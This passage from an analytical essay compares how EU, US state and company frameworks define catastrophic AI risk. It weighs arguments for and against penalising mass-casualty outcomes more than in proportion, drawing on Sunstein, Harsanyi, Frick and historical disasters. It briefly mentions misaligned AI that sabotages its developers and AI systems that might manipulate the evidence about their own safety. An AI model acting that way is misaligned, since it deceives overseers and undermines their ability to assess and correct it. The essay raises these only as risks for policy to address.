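The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues published in July 2025.

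Signatories commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk, judging each model against them, and using the results to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using it. According to CSET, a Georgetown research centre, the criteria are risk tiers that must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and set in advance. A company is supposed to release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level, but the company itself decides what level is acceptable.

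The Code requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may do so in words, for instance by calling an outcome unlikely and its impact high. A company could therefore comply with the Code using a steep criterion line, a neutral one, or none.

CSET considers it critical that developers fix the tiers in advance, because a company then can't loosen its tolerance just before a release it badly wants to make. This only helps if the tiers don't change. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of them revised a capability threshold. Such changes aren't necessarily self-serving, and Anthropic logs and explains them. California requires a justification within 30 days of any material change. Still, thresholds would not constrain a company much if it could revise them twice in four months.

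### What the companies count as catastrophic

Most frontier developers' frameworks are meant to fulfill a promise made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The companies could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors, and most chose capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

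Anthropic's policy focuses on harms far larger than 50 casualties. It defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to adopt any statutory definition. Anthropic addresses California's definition in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it uses one definition for the law and another for its own decisions.

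The policy describes likelihood only in words. For most of its thresholds, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Its threshold for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) concerns sabotage that would lead to "substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. This harm is itself an increase in probability, but the policy doesn't specify how large an increase is too large. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but the policy requires only reasoning about the level of risk that remains after safeguards and an explanation of why the benefits justify it.

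This balancing replaced something closer to a limit. GovAI explains that Anthropic would have paused under the first version of the policy if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now says it can't commit on its own to everything it recommends for the industry, because the least careful developers would set the pace if the others stopped. If its case for going ahead depends largely on the risk that competitors would pose anyway, the board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve the report.

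**OpenAI.** The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of casualties, which is also well above the states' floor. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would fall short of OpenAI's definition. The framework has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if, for example, it can enable experts to develop a highly dangerous new one. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. OpenAI tracks only risks it finds plausible and wants safeguards to minimize them sufficiently, which again leaves the probability to judgement.

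**Google DeepMind.** The "critical capability levels" in the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* come closest to the language of decision theory. A model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if its help to actors with low or medium resources would add to expected harm at a severe scale. Like a limit on expected deaths, this wording suggests a neutral weighting, at least among outcomes bad enough to count as severe. However, the framework gives no figure for severe harm, and it would need one to turn this wording into a limit.

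| Law or framework | Harm | Money | Single incident required | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same | Yes | Same |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same | Same | Yes | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | No | Developer estimates it and chooses the acceptable level |
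| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential or globally destabilizing; COVID-19 scale for novel weapons | No figure | No | "Significantly more likely" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Plausible; safeguards must minimize it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe", no figure | No figure | No | Part of "expected harm", no figure |

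### Do safeguards get stricter as the death toll rises?

All three state laws allow frameworks to contain "multiple-tiered thresholds", and most frameworks have tiers. A tier could work like a point on a criterion line if it tied a larger death toll to a lower tolerated probability. OpenAI's tiers, High and Critical, instead describe how much a model can do, and both refer to the same threshold of severe harm.

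Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons come closest to a counterexample, because the safeguards rise with the expected harm. Anthropic states a scale of harm, that of COVID-19, only for the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. It recommends that the industry meet a stricter standard of protection at that threshold, probably including security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing the model.

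It would be a mistake to read this as a penalty on large death tolls, because the attackers also differ between the two thresholds. At the lower threshold they are individuals or small teams with basic technical training, and at the higher one they are teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Anthropic ties the level of security to how capable the attackers are, so more capable attackers would require stronger security even if the potential harm were the same. The company's own plan also strengthens protections less between the thresholds than its recommendation does. At the higher threshold it promises protections at least as strong as those at the lower one, applied to more uses of the model, along with work on early detection and advice to policymakers.

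To meet the standard of proof at either threshold, the developer has to argue that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause the harm in question. The slope this implies depends on what "significantly" means. If it means the same increase in probability at both thresholds, the tolerated probability doesn't fall as the death toll rises, and the slope is zero.

It could instead mean an increase relative to the existing risk. Suppose, for illustration, that without the model the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 100, and the chance of one that kills a million is 1 in 10,000. If a rise of up to one tenth counts as insignificant, the developer may add up to 1 in 1,000 to the first probability and 1 in 100,000 to the second. That allows one additional expected death a year from the smaller attack and ten from the larger. The slope is two thirds,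 below the neutral slope of 1, so the test is more lenient towards the larger attack. With other baseline figures, the slope could be above 1. The slope of a relative test of marginal risk depends on how common attacks of each size already are, not on an ethical view about mass casualties.

Requiring stronger safety arguments for worse outcomes might have some of the same effect as lowering the tolerated probability. Anthropic calls for very high evidentiary standards once AI systems can automate research, partly because such systems might manipulate the evidence about themselves. A developer that has to be surer a worse outcome won't happen is in practice tolerating a lower probability of it. But nobody outside the company could say how much lower, and HSE's proportion factor has the same problem.

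### The floor in federal proposals

Congress may replace the state laws with a single national one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that would create federal requirements for frontier models. Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal for federal rules the same month. To stay consistent with existing state law, it recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

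Anthropic thus recommends to Congress a floor that it doesn't use in its own policy. This can be reasonable because the law and the policy may serve different purposes. If the law mainly requires companies to assess risks and publish the results, a low floor adds little burden and covers smaller disasters that may give warning of larger ones. A company deciding whether to stop developing a model needs a higher bar, or at least a second one, since it would be strange to give a small chance of 51 injuries the same weight as a small chance of human extinction. The objection to the 50-person floor becomes stronger as the consequences of meeting it become more serious. If meeting it led to a ban on release, any single probability threshold would be too strict about the smallest events covered or too lax about the largest.

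### Why the numbers are missing

The state legislatures left out probabilities because they weren't trying to limit risk. California's findings describe a law meant to create transparency, balance the technology's benefits against its risks and spare smaller companies. New York's findings are similar.

Developers use capability thresholds because they can't measure the risk itself. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It has also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need, which it found too rigid, and now asks for arguments that a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, likewise treats capability thresholds as the practical choice while the science of estimating AI risk is immature. Ziosi and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues, who compare AI with aviation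 and nuclear power, point to the same difficulty in measuring risk.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, draws a different lesson from the same shortage of data. In 2025 it published recommendations that companies and governments aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety, and set them before the harm occurs. HSE did roughly this when it based its benchmark on the Canvey Island decision.

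Companies probably have another, unstated reason not to publish a numerical threshold. If a firm published the yearly probability at which it would tolerate killing 5,000 people, newspapers would report the figure, and it would come up in court after an accident. Chemical companies avoid this because the regulator publishes the number.

The difficulty of estimating probabilities is a good reason to leave figures like "1 in 500,000" out of a framework, but it doesn't justify using only one level of harm. Without estimating any frequency, a developer could set tiers at, say, 50, 50,000 and 50 million deaths, and require stronger safeguards and better evidence at each higher tier. The tiers would show that larger disasters must be rarer. To say how much rarer, the developer would still need a view about whether a death counts for more when many others die with it.

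## The case for penalising mass-casualty outcomes more than in proportion

People want a slope above 1 for two different reasons. Some think that every death counts the same, but that large disasters do further damage that small accidents don't, by overwhelming hospitals or bringing down governments (the instrumental case). Others think that many deaths together are worse in themselves than the same deaths apart, even if the disaster harms nothing else (the intrinsic case). Both could lead a regulator to draw the same line, but they need different support, and the instrumental case is much stronger.

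### The instrumental argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Each death is equally bad, however many other people die.
2. Large disasters cause harm beyond the deaths that a risk assessment counts.
3. Past some size, this extra harm grows faster than the death toll.
4. The risk assessment leaves the extra harm out.

The third premise matters most. The total harm of a disaster can be written as

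$$B(N) = N + H(N)$$

where H(N) is the extra harm, measured as the number of deaths that would be equally bad. A regulator who wants the same cap on expected harm for every size of disaster would allow a frequency of K/B(N), where K is a constant. If H(N) is always half of N, the line is lower but its slope is still 1. It becomes steeper than 1 only where the extra harm *per death* rises with N.

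Limited hospital capacity is the most familiar reason to expect such a rise. A region with 300 intensive-care beds can treat 300 critical patients nearly as well as ten, but the next hundred get worse care, and so does anyone who has a heart attack that week. The loss of outside help is another reason. After most disasters, rescuers, engineers and money arrive from unaffected places, but a disaster that covers a whole continent also hits the people who would have come to help. At the extreme, Rheinberger and Treich doubt that courts would function after a large asteroid strike, or that the Maldives could fully insure against the sinking of its islands.

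Liability law also works less well for large disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose damages are $10 million per death and a company is worth $10 billion. It can pay in full for 1,000 deaths, but only a hundredth of the damages for 100,000. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. This is a good argument for regulation or compulsory insurance, but it doesn't show that each death in a larger disaster is worse. A neutral limit, properly enforced, would already make the company treat the larger disaster as 100 times as bad.

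Irreversibility is harder to define. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. He identifies two more useful meanings. A loss can be different in kind from anything that might replace it, as when a species dies out, or it can remove an option that people would have wanted once they knew more. Sunstein recommends paying a premium for precaution only on the basis of the second meaning.

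An example shows how the premium works. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of producing a benefit worth 20 and a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss worth 100. Starting now has an expected value of 18 − 10 = 8. If a year of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, the developer could cancel in the bad case, and the expected value would be 18, minus whatever is lost by waiting. The developer should therefore be willing to lose up to 10 in expected value by waiting that year.

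Nobody in this example gives the large loss extra weight, so someone neutral about catastrophe would make the same choice. The reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it can't recall afterwards. But it supports a slope above 1 only if larger disasters are also harder to undo. They often are, though a small accident can do permanent damage too.

### Does harm per death rise with scale?

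Epidemics provide some of the best evidence that large disasters cause further deaths by straining health care. Sameer Kadri and colleagues studied 558 American hospitals during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic and linked nearly a quarter of the Covid deaths there to surging caseloads. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed about 11,300 people in West Africa. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated that, if the epidemic halved access to health care in the three worst-hit countries, it also caused about 10,600 deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis. The total death toll would then be nearly double the official one.

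Dam failures and wars can have larger multipliers. When the Banqiao dam and others in central China failed in 1975, the flood drowned about 26,000 people and the famine and epidemics that followed killed another 145,000, by one common estimate. Historians dispute both figures. The 1963 Vajont dam disaster in Italy killed about 2,000 people but led to no famine, because the rest of the country was intact and could send help. A 2008 report for the Geneva Declaration, a diplomatic initiative on armed violence, estimated that recent wars caused three to 15 indirect deaths for each violent one. Poverty and the state of health services before the war explain much of that range, so the multiplier doesn't depend only on the war's size.

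Some societies have also recovered from enormous losses. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that the typical Japanese city bombed in the Second World War regained its relative size within 15 years. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, yet most states and the Church survived, and English labourers' wages rose strongly over the following century. Higher wages don't make up for the deaths, but they are evidence against the idea that a society collapses once it loses some fixed share of its people.

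AIDS poses a different problem for the argument. It killed people gradually over decades, yet it cut life expectancy by more than ten years in several southern African countries, orphaned millions of children and weakened schools and clinics. So deaths spread over time can cause much of the institutional damage that people associate with catastrophes. Sudden disasters also sometimes bring reforms that a steady toll doesn't. The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, led the United States to pass a law in 1986 on emergency planning for chemical accidents.

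Public fear also adds harm, but it follows the death toll only loosely. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they drove instead of flying. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it set back the American nuclear industry. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that an accident's wider impact depends partly on what it signals about future trouble, which a function of the number of deaths can't capture.

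None of these cases compares disasters of different sizes with everything else held equal, but they make it likely that harm per death rises when a disaster overwhelms local services, perhaps by a factor of two and sometimes by more. They are weak evidence about disasters that kill hundreds of millions, because only one past loss is comparable, and it happened in a mostly rural world. A modern city depends on electricity, fuel and food from far away, so a reasonable guess is that it would recover less easily than a medieval one.

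### Sunstein's three problems

Sunstein's best-known example concerns a loss on that scale. A government faces three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths, and can eliminate each one at a given cost. The right-hand columns of the table give the problems' scores under disutility functions with exponents of 1.2 and 2. Advisers to America's nuclear regulator proposed the lower exponent in 1980.

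| Problem | Expected deaths | Score, exponent 1.2 | Score, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million chance of 200 million deaths | 200 | about 9,100 | 40 billion |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 200 | about 660 | 80,000 |
| 200 deaths for certain | 200 | about 580 | 40,000 |

Standard cost-benefit analysis values eliminating each of the three problems equally, at $1.6 billion if each life is worth the roughly $8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency used when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. Sunstein would give the first problem priority. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. He also worries that governments would in practice put it last, because people neglect very unlikely harms.

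His ranking is plausible, and the instrumental argument explains it well. A country that lost two-thirds of its people would probably also lose much of what the survivors need to stay alive. But the ranking concerns only one extremely large disaster, so someone could accept it and still apply a slope of 1 to everything between 50 deaths and a million.

Another of Sunstein's examples gives only weak support for a disproportionate penalty. A City Journal review of his book *Worst-Case Scenarios* quotes him as saying that a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50 percent chance of 200. Both come to 100 expected deaths, so a defender of neutrality would agree. The reviewer goes further, saying that the larger event, such as a terrorist attack, would have a much stronger psychological effect on the public.

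Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators take special precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophic outcome is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for this rule. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come in the distant future. Third, regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that they can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

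The first two of the three are about mistakes that give catastrophes too little weight, and correcting them only returns a government to neutrality. The third is about missing probabilities, which raises separate questions about extreme outcomes and extinction. None of the three is a claim that a death counts for more in a large disaster, so the principle supports a steep line less than its name suggests. Most of the support it does give comes from Sunstein's separate judgement about the 200 million.

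Sunstein also limits how far regulators should take the principle. He has long criticized versions of the precautionary principle that forbid any risky step, because precautions carry their own risks, some of which may be catastrophic. He wants regulators to weigh the costs of precautions. Rheinberger and Treich cite an earlier book in which he argues that rich countries spend too much on preventing unlikely disasters that the public dreads. The two positions are compatible if people overreact to vivid dangers and ignore obscure ones, but then a blanket penalty on large disasters would correct some errors and worsen others.

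### Why the President and Vice President fly separately

The US President and Vice President don't travel together, so that a single crash can't kill both. Suppose each flight has a 1 in a million chance of a fatal crash. If they share a plane, that is also the chance that both die. If they take separate planes, the chance that both die falls to 1 in a trillion, but the chance that at least one dies rises to almost 2 in a million. Expected deaths are the same either way. The country accepts a higher chance of losing one leader to make losing both extremely rare, which fits the formal definition of catastrophe aversion.

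The President and Vice President fly separately because one crash would remove both the officeholder and the successor, not because of the number of deaths. The economist Thomas Schelling described a family that would do better to fly together. Four relatives must fly, and they know that one of the four available planes is defective but not which. Each has a 1 in 4 chance of dying whatever they do. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and leave three to mourn. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that everyone lives, and otherwise all four die and none is left to grieve. Schelling thought that society should encourage them to take the same plane.

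For ordinary people, then, bunching matters when a group does something that nobody outside it could take over, such as the staff of a region's only hospital or the few engineers who know how to restart a power grid. A large disaster doesn't necessarily wipe out such a group. If 100 people scattered across a country share an essential skill and a plague kills 90 percent of the population at random, the chance that all 100 die is 0.9 to the power 100, or about 1 in 38,000. A bomb at their annual conference could kill them all and barely change an FN curve. A society can protect itself by spreading out the people it can't replace, but a steep criterion line does little to encourage that.

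### When many deaths together are worse in themselves

Suppose 1,000 strangers in different countries die of the same undetected cause in the same second. No hospital is overwhelmed, and nobody ever learns that the deaths are connected. The intrinsic version implies that this is still worse than 1,000 similar deaths spread over many years, whereas the two are equally bad if every death counts equally and only the side effects differ.

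Defenders can reply that the example leaves out what matters, the loss of a community. When a flood kills everyone in a village, it also ends a dialect, a web of friendships and most living memory of the dead. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and a community may be a whole of this kind. Similarly, the Genocide Convention of 1948 makes destroying a national, ethnic, racial or religious group a crime separate from the murders involved.

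This is the best form of the intrinsic argument, but it doesn't support a rule based on the number of deaths. Five hundred deaths could wipe out a small people, while 500,000 spread across large nations might wipe out none. If losing a community makes the disaster worse, a regulator should count lost communities instead of deaths.

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, separates two attitudes that are easy to confuse. She compares three risks to the same 1,000 people, and each risk has one expected death. In the first, each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, as with high cholesterol. In the second, there is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 risk of dying, as with a drug that is probably safe but might cause cancer. In the third, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them die.

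Someone may dislike the third risk because so many could die. Linnerooth-Buyer thinks this attitude invites the objection that it values lives more if they are lost in large numbers. Someone may instead dislike both the second and third risks because a single chance event settles everyone's fate or exposure, and nobody has any say in it. Linnerooth-Buyer finds this attitude easier to defend ethically, although economists often call it irrational.

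Aversion to a shared fate fits AI rather well. When a company releases a model that might help someone start an epidemic, it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. But their objection is about control and consent, and it applies to ten people as much as to ten million. It supports asking the public, or at least its representatives, how much risk to allow, but it doesn't help determine how the limit should fall as N rises.

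The remaining argument rests only on the claim that each death is worse when more people die in the same event. Economists can build this preference into welfare functions, and some decision theorists reach similar rankings by allowing a cautious person to give extra weight to bad outcomes. But neither approach gives the relative of someone who died alone a reason why that death should count for less.

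### An exponent or a better estimate?

Critics of the instrumental version accept that disasters have side effects but say these belong in the estimate of harm. If an epidemic kills 11,000 people directly and 10,000 more by closing clinics, the assessor should count 21,000 deaths. Applying an exponent to the death toll instead obscures how many indirect deaths are being assumed, and counts them twice if the estimate already includes them.

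Defenders fairly reply that nobody can yet forecast how an AI-enabled attack would affect food supplies or governments, and that leaving these effects out of the estimate amounts to setting them at zero. A rough extra penalty may well be more accurate than zero. That is a good reason to have one, but it should appear as a separate figure that people can see and dispute, and it should depend on the type of disaster. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid for months might kill few people at first but badly damage a country's ability to recover, while a virus might kill many more and leave the grid running. Applying an exponent to the initial death toll gives the cyberattack too little weight. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk avoids this problem by naming the destabilization of global systems directly.

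Critics also object that the argument doesn't lead to any particular exponent. Sunstein's ranking holds for every exponent above 1, but the table shows that the first problem is about 16 times as bad as the third at an exponent of 1.2 and a million times as bad at an exponent of 2.

The historical cases suggest a slope slightly above 1. If an accident with 50 deaths causes no extra harm, and the harm per death doubles by the time the toll reaches 11,000, as the Ebola estimate implies, the slope is about 1.13. The disputed Banqiao figures give about 1.3. With a slope of 2, and 50 deaths still counted as 50, one disaster that kills a million people would be as bad as 20 billion separate deaths, which is more than twice the number of people alive.

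The penalty probably shouldn't follow a constant exponent. If services cope with the first 10,000 deaths and each further death causes one indirect death, harm per death is 1.5 times the normal level at 20,000 deaths and 1.9 times at 100,000, but it always stays below 2. The matching criterion line is steep just past 10,000 deaths and then returns almost to a slope of 1. If a society instead collapses at some number of deaths, the line should drop sharply there, much like Hong Kong's cut-off at 1,000 deaths. An AI regulator persuaded by the instrumental argument would therefore have to estimate how many deaths it takes for outside help to run out and what happens after that, and would set a stricter limit from that point on.

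## The case for giving every expected death the same weight

Defenders of neutrality include indirect deaths in the estimate of a disaster's harm and give every death the same weight. They argue that someone who drowns alone loses as many years of life, and the same plans and friendships, as someone who drowns with 999 others. So 1,000 deaths are 1,000 times as bad as one, and a government should choose the policy that saves the most lives in expectation.

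### Ten deaths or six

Suppose a safety agency has £20 million a year and two ways to spend it. Rebuilding dangerous road junctions would prevent ten deaths a year, one at a time. Protecting a chemical store would remove a 6 in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 1,000 people, or six expected deaths a year. The table scores both options with the exponents from Sunstein's example.

| Option | Expected deaths prevented a year | Score, exponent 1.2 | Score, exponent 2 |
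|---|---|---|---|
| Road junctions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chemical store | 6 | about 24 | 6,000 |

An agency that applies an exponent above about 1.07 will protect the store. Over 50 years, that choice leads to 200 more expected deaths than protecting the junctions. There is a 74 percent chance that the store would not have exploded in that time even without protection, in which case the agency will have saved nobody while 500 people died at the junctions.

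The argument from opportunity cost has four premises.

1. The agency can't afford both options.
2. The estimates include every death that each option would prevent, direct or indirect.
3. A death at a junction is as bad as a death in the explosion.
4. The agency should use its safety budget to prevent as much loss of life as it can.

It follows that the agency should rebuild the junctions. People who favour a penalty because large disasters do extra damage will question the second premise, and they may be right. If each direct death in the explosion led to one indirect death, protecting the store would save 12 lives a year, and a neutral agency would choose it too. The argument is strongest against people who reject the third premise because they think deaths are worse in themselves when they happen together. They have to explain why the agency should let four more people die each year.

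In *When lives are in your hands*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and colleagues (1990) consider, among other questions, what attitude to risk an official should take when making risky decisions on behalf of others. They think the official should usually follow the public's wishes, but they look for exceptions. In a 1988 version that Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, they find it more compelling that officials have a moral obligation to "save as many lives as possible", which they take to imply risk neutrality.

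Linnerooth-Buyer objects to the fourth premise. Nearly all spending uses money that could save lives elsewhere, yet nobody thinks a government should cancel every programme that doesn't lengthen life. That is true, so an agency may sometimes buy something other than survival, such as public confidence in the chemical industry. But it should then state what it is buying and that doing so gives up four lives a year.

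### When nobody's own risk changes

The city of a million people is a cleaner test because its inhabitants can face their yearly risk of 1 in a million either all together or independently.

1. Each inhabitant has the same chance of dying under either hazard.
2. Each inhabitant cares only about their own survival, so nobody has a reason beforehand to prefer one hazard to the other.
3. If nobody affected has a reason to prefer one option, the regulator has none either.

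The third premise is a version of the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means judged by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) uses a more common version, under which a decision maker should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any alternative does.

A regulator who penalises large accidents can violate even that version. With an exponent of 2, the city-wide hazard scores a million, while independent accidents that kill an average of 900 people a year score only about 811,000. The regulator would therefore prefer to expose every inhabitant to an independent 9 in 10,000 risk of death than to a 1 in a million risk of all dying together, although each person's risk would be 900 times higher. A limit on individual risk like HSE's would cap the independent risk at 1 in 10,000, but that would still allow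 100 expected deaths a year instead of one. Even with an exponent of 1.2, the regulator would accept a ninefold increase in each person's risk to avoid the city-wide hazard.

Some philosophers reject the ex ante Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against it using cases where one option gives everyone slightly better prospects but makes the outcome much worse for those who end up worst off. One case is an American task force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend mammograms. Their objection doesn't obviously support the penalty, though, because the victims in the city end up equally badly off under either hazard.

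### Harsanyi's theorem

The ex ante Pareto principle cannot rank policies that raise some people's risk and lower other people's, as most do. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that covers these cases under three assumptions.

1. Each person ranks risky options by expected utility, meaning that they give each possible outcome a number and average the numbers by probability.
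2. The social planner, an imaginary official who ranks options for everyone, does the same.
3. The planner follows the ex ante Pareto principle, including the version about indifference.

The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If we also assume that each person's utility depends only on whether they survive, and that everyone has the same weight, the planner's utility is the number of survivors. The planner therefore ranks options by expected deaths.

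A short proof shows where an exponent conflicts with these assumptions. Let D(N) be the badness of N deaths, with D(0) = 0. One hazard is certain to kill exactly one of N people, chosen at random. Another has a 1 in N chance of killing all of them. Each person's risk is 1 in N either way, so the planner must be indifferent:

$$D(1) = \frac{1}{N}\,D(N), \quad \text{so} \quad D(N) = N \cdot D(1)$$

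This equation holds only when the exponent is 1. With an exponent of 2 and ten people, for example, the hazard that threatens all ten scores 10 and the other scores 1.

Harsanyi thought his assumptions almost trivial. Mongin (1994) quotes his remark that the theorem relies "merely on Pareto-optimality and on the Bayesian rationality postulates". A small departure from them also makes little difference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a planner who only nearly respects unanimous preferences still ends up close to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

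The theorem's ethical meaning is more contentious, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces a long debate about it. Amartya Sen and John Weymark, for instance, doubted that utilities that only represent choices between gambles measure how well people's lives go. The theorem also leaves the weights open, so it allows a planner to count a child's death for more than a 90-year-old's. Giving everyone equal weight requires a separate moral judgement. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey finds that the most disturbing feature of a utilitarian sum is its indifference to how utility is distributed. But none of these complaints is a reason to think that deaths are worse when they happen together.

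### The value of a statistical life

Government economists usually reach neutrality through cost-benefit analysis, using the value per statistical life. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) defines this as the change in wealth that would compensate someone for a small change in their risk of dying, divided by the change in risk. If each of the city's million inhabitants would pay $8 a year to remove a 1 in a million risk of dying, the value per statistical life is $8 million. Together they would pay that amount each year to prevent one expected death.

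The calculation uses only each person's wealth and probability of death. It gives the same answer whether the inhabitants would die together or separately, which is why Adler and colleagues find that cost-benefit analysis can't be averse to catastrophe. (The same goes for the three standard welfare functions they examine.)

In cost-benefit theory, the value of preventing a death rises with the person's wealth, and also with their existing risk of dying, because money is worth less to someone who will probably die anyway. Agencies mostly ignore this and use one figure for everyone. Adler and colleagues mention that American officials rejected a higher value for airline passengers, even though the passengers would have paid for the regulation and benefited from it. The Environmental Protection Agency met a hostile reaction when it used a lower value for older people. Equal weighting in practice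 is therefore based more on a widely shared moral view than on economic theory.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Many philosophers see a drawback in adding up harms across people, because enough headaches would outweigh a death. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism avoids this by calling an action right only if one could justify it to each affected person individually. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) extends the view to risk by measuring each person's complaint by what they could expect before the outcome is known.

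In Frick's main example, as Rüger presents it, a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the vaccines have expected values of 8 and 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose the riskier vaccine, although about 1,000 children will die, because the government can tell every family that it did what was best for their child.

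If the riskier vaccine instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for all million children at once, the expected value for each child would still be 9.99, so nobody would have a stronger complaint than before. Frick's reasoning therefore gives the government no reason to prefer separate failures to a common one, and it reaches this conclusion without adding different people's losses together. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) raises the worry that a contractualism based entirely on expected outcomes may recommend the same choices as cost-benefit analysis.

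Neutrality and ex ante contractualism disagree when people face unequal risks. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a case in which there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will die, while 100 Texans face certain death, and a rescuer can help only one group. Neutrality favours the New Yorkers, because 800 of them are expected to die compared with 100 Texans, even though the rescue will almost certainly prove unnecessary. Ex ante contractualism favours the Texans, because each of them has a far stronger claim than any single New Yorker. Francis sides with the New Yorkers, despite agreeing that headaches can't outweigh a death.

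The choice between the junctions and the chemical store could also divide them. If the ten road deaths fall among 10 million drivers, each driver's risk is 1 in a million, while each of the store's 1,000 neighbours faces a risk of 6 in 1,000. A contractualist would protect the neighbours, as would a regulator with a steep penalty, but the contractualist's reason would be the high risk to each neighbour. Frick allows that other moral reasons, about people's wellbeing, can outweigh individual complaints, so he could still prefer to save the ten drivers.

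Rüger makes a sharper objection with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces a bystander to choose whether he shoots at one box or the other 25. The one box is made of ordinary glass, and shooting at it kills the hostage inside. The other 25 have thicker glass that stops the bullets, but the splinters disfigure the hostages, whose wellbeing falls from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires saving Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected wellbeing is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view lets Zeta die, and Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make that difference.

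Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, identifies a related problem. A person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. "Zeta" has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, but "the hostage in the ordinary box" is certain to be there. Unless we restrict which descriptions count, the Pareto principle gives inconsistent results.

These are serious difficulties for any view on which people's ignorance of their fate makes a policy acceptable, but they don't lead to a penalty on large accidents. According to Francis, many contractualists who look at outcomes still discount complaints by the chance that anyone is harmed. In the city, the chance that somebody dies in a given year is about 63 percent if the risks are independent and 1 in a million if everyone dies together, so these contractualists would probably prefer the hazard that would kill everyone together.

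### Reasons about other people

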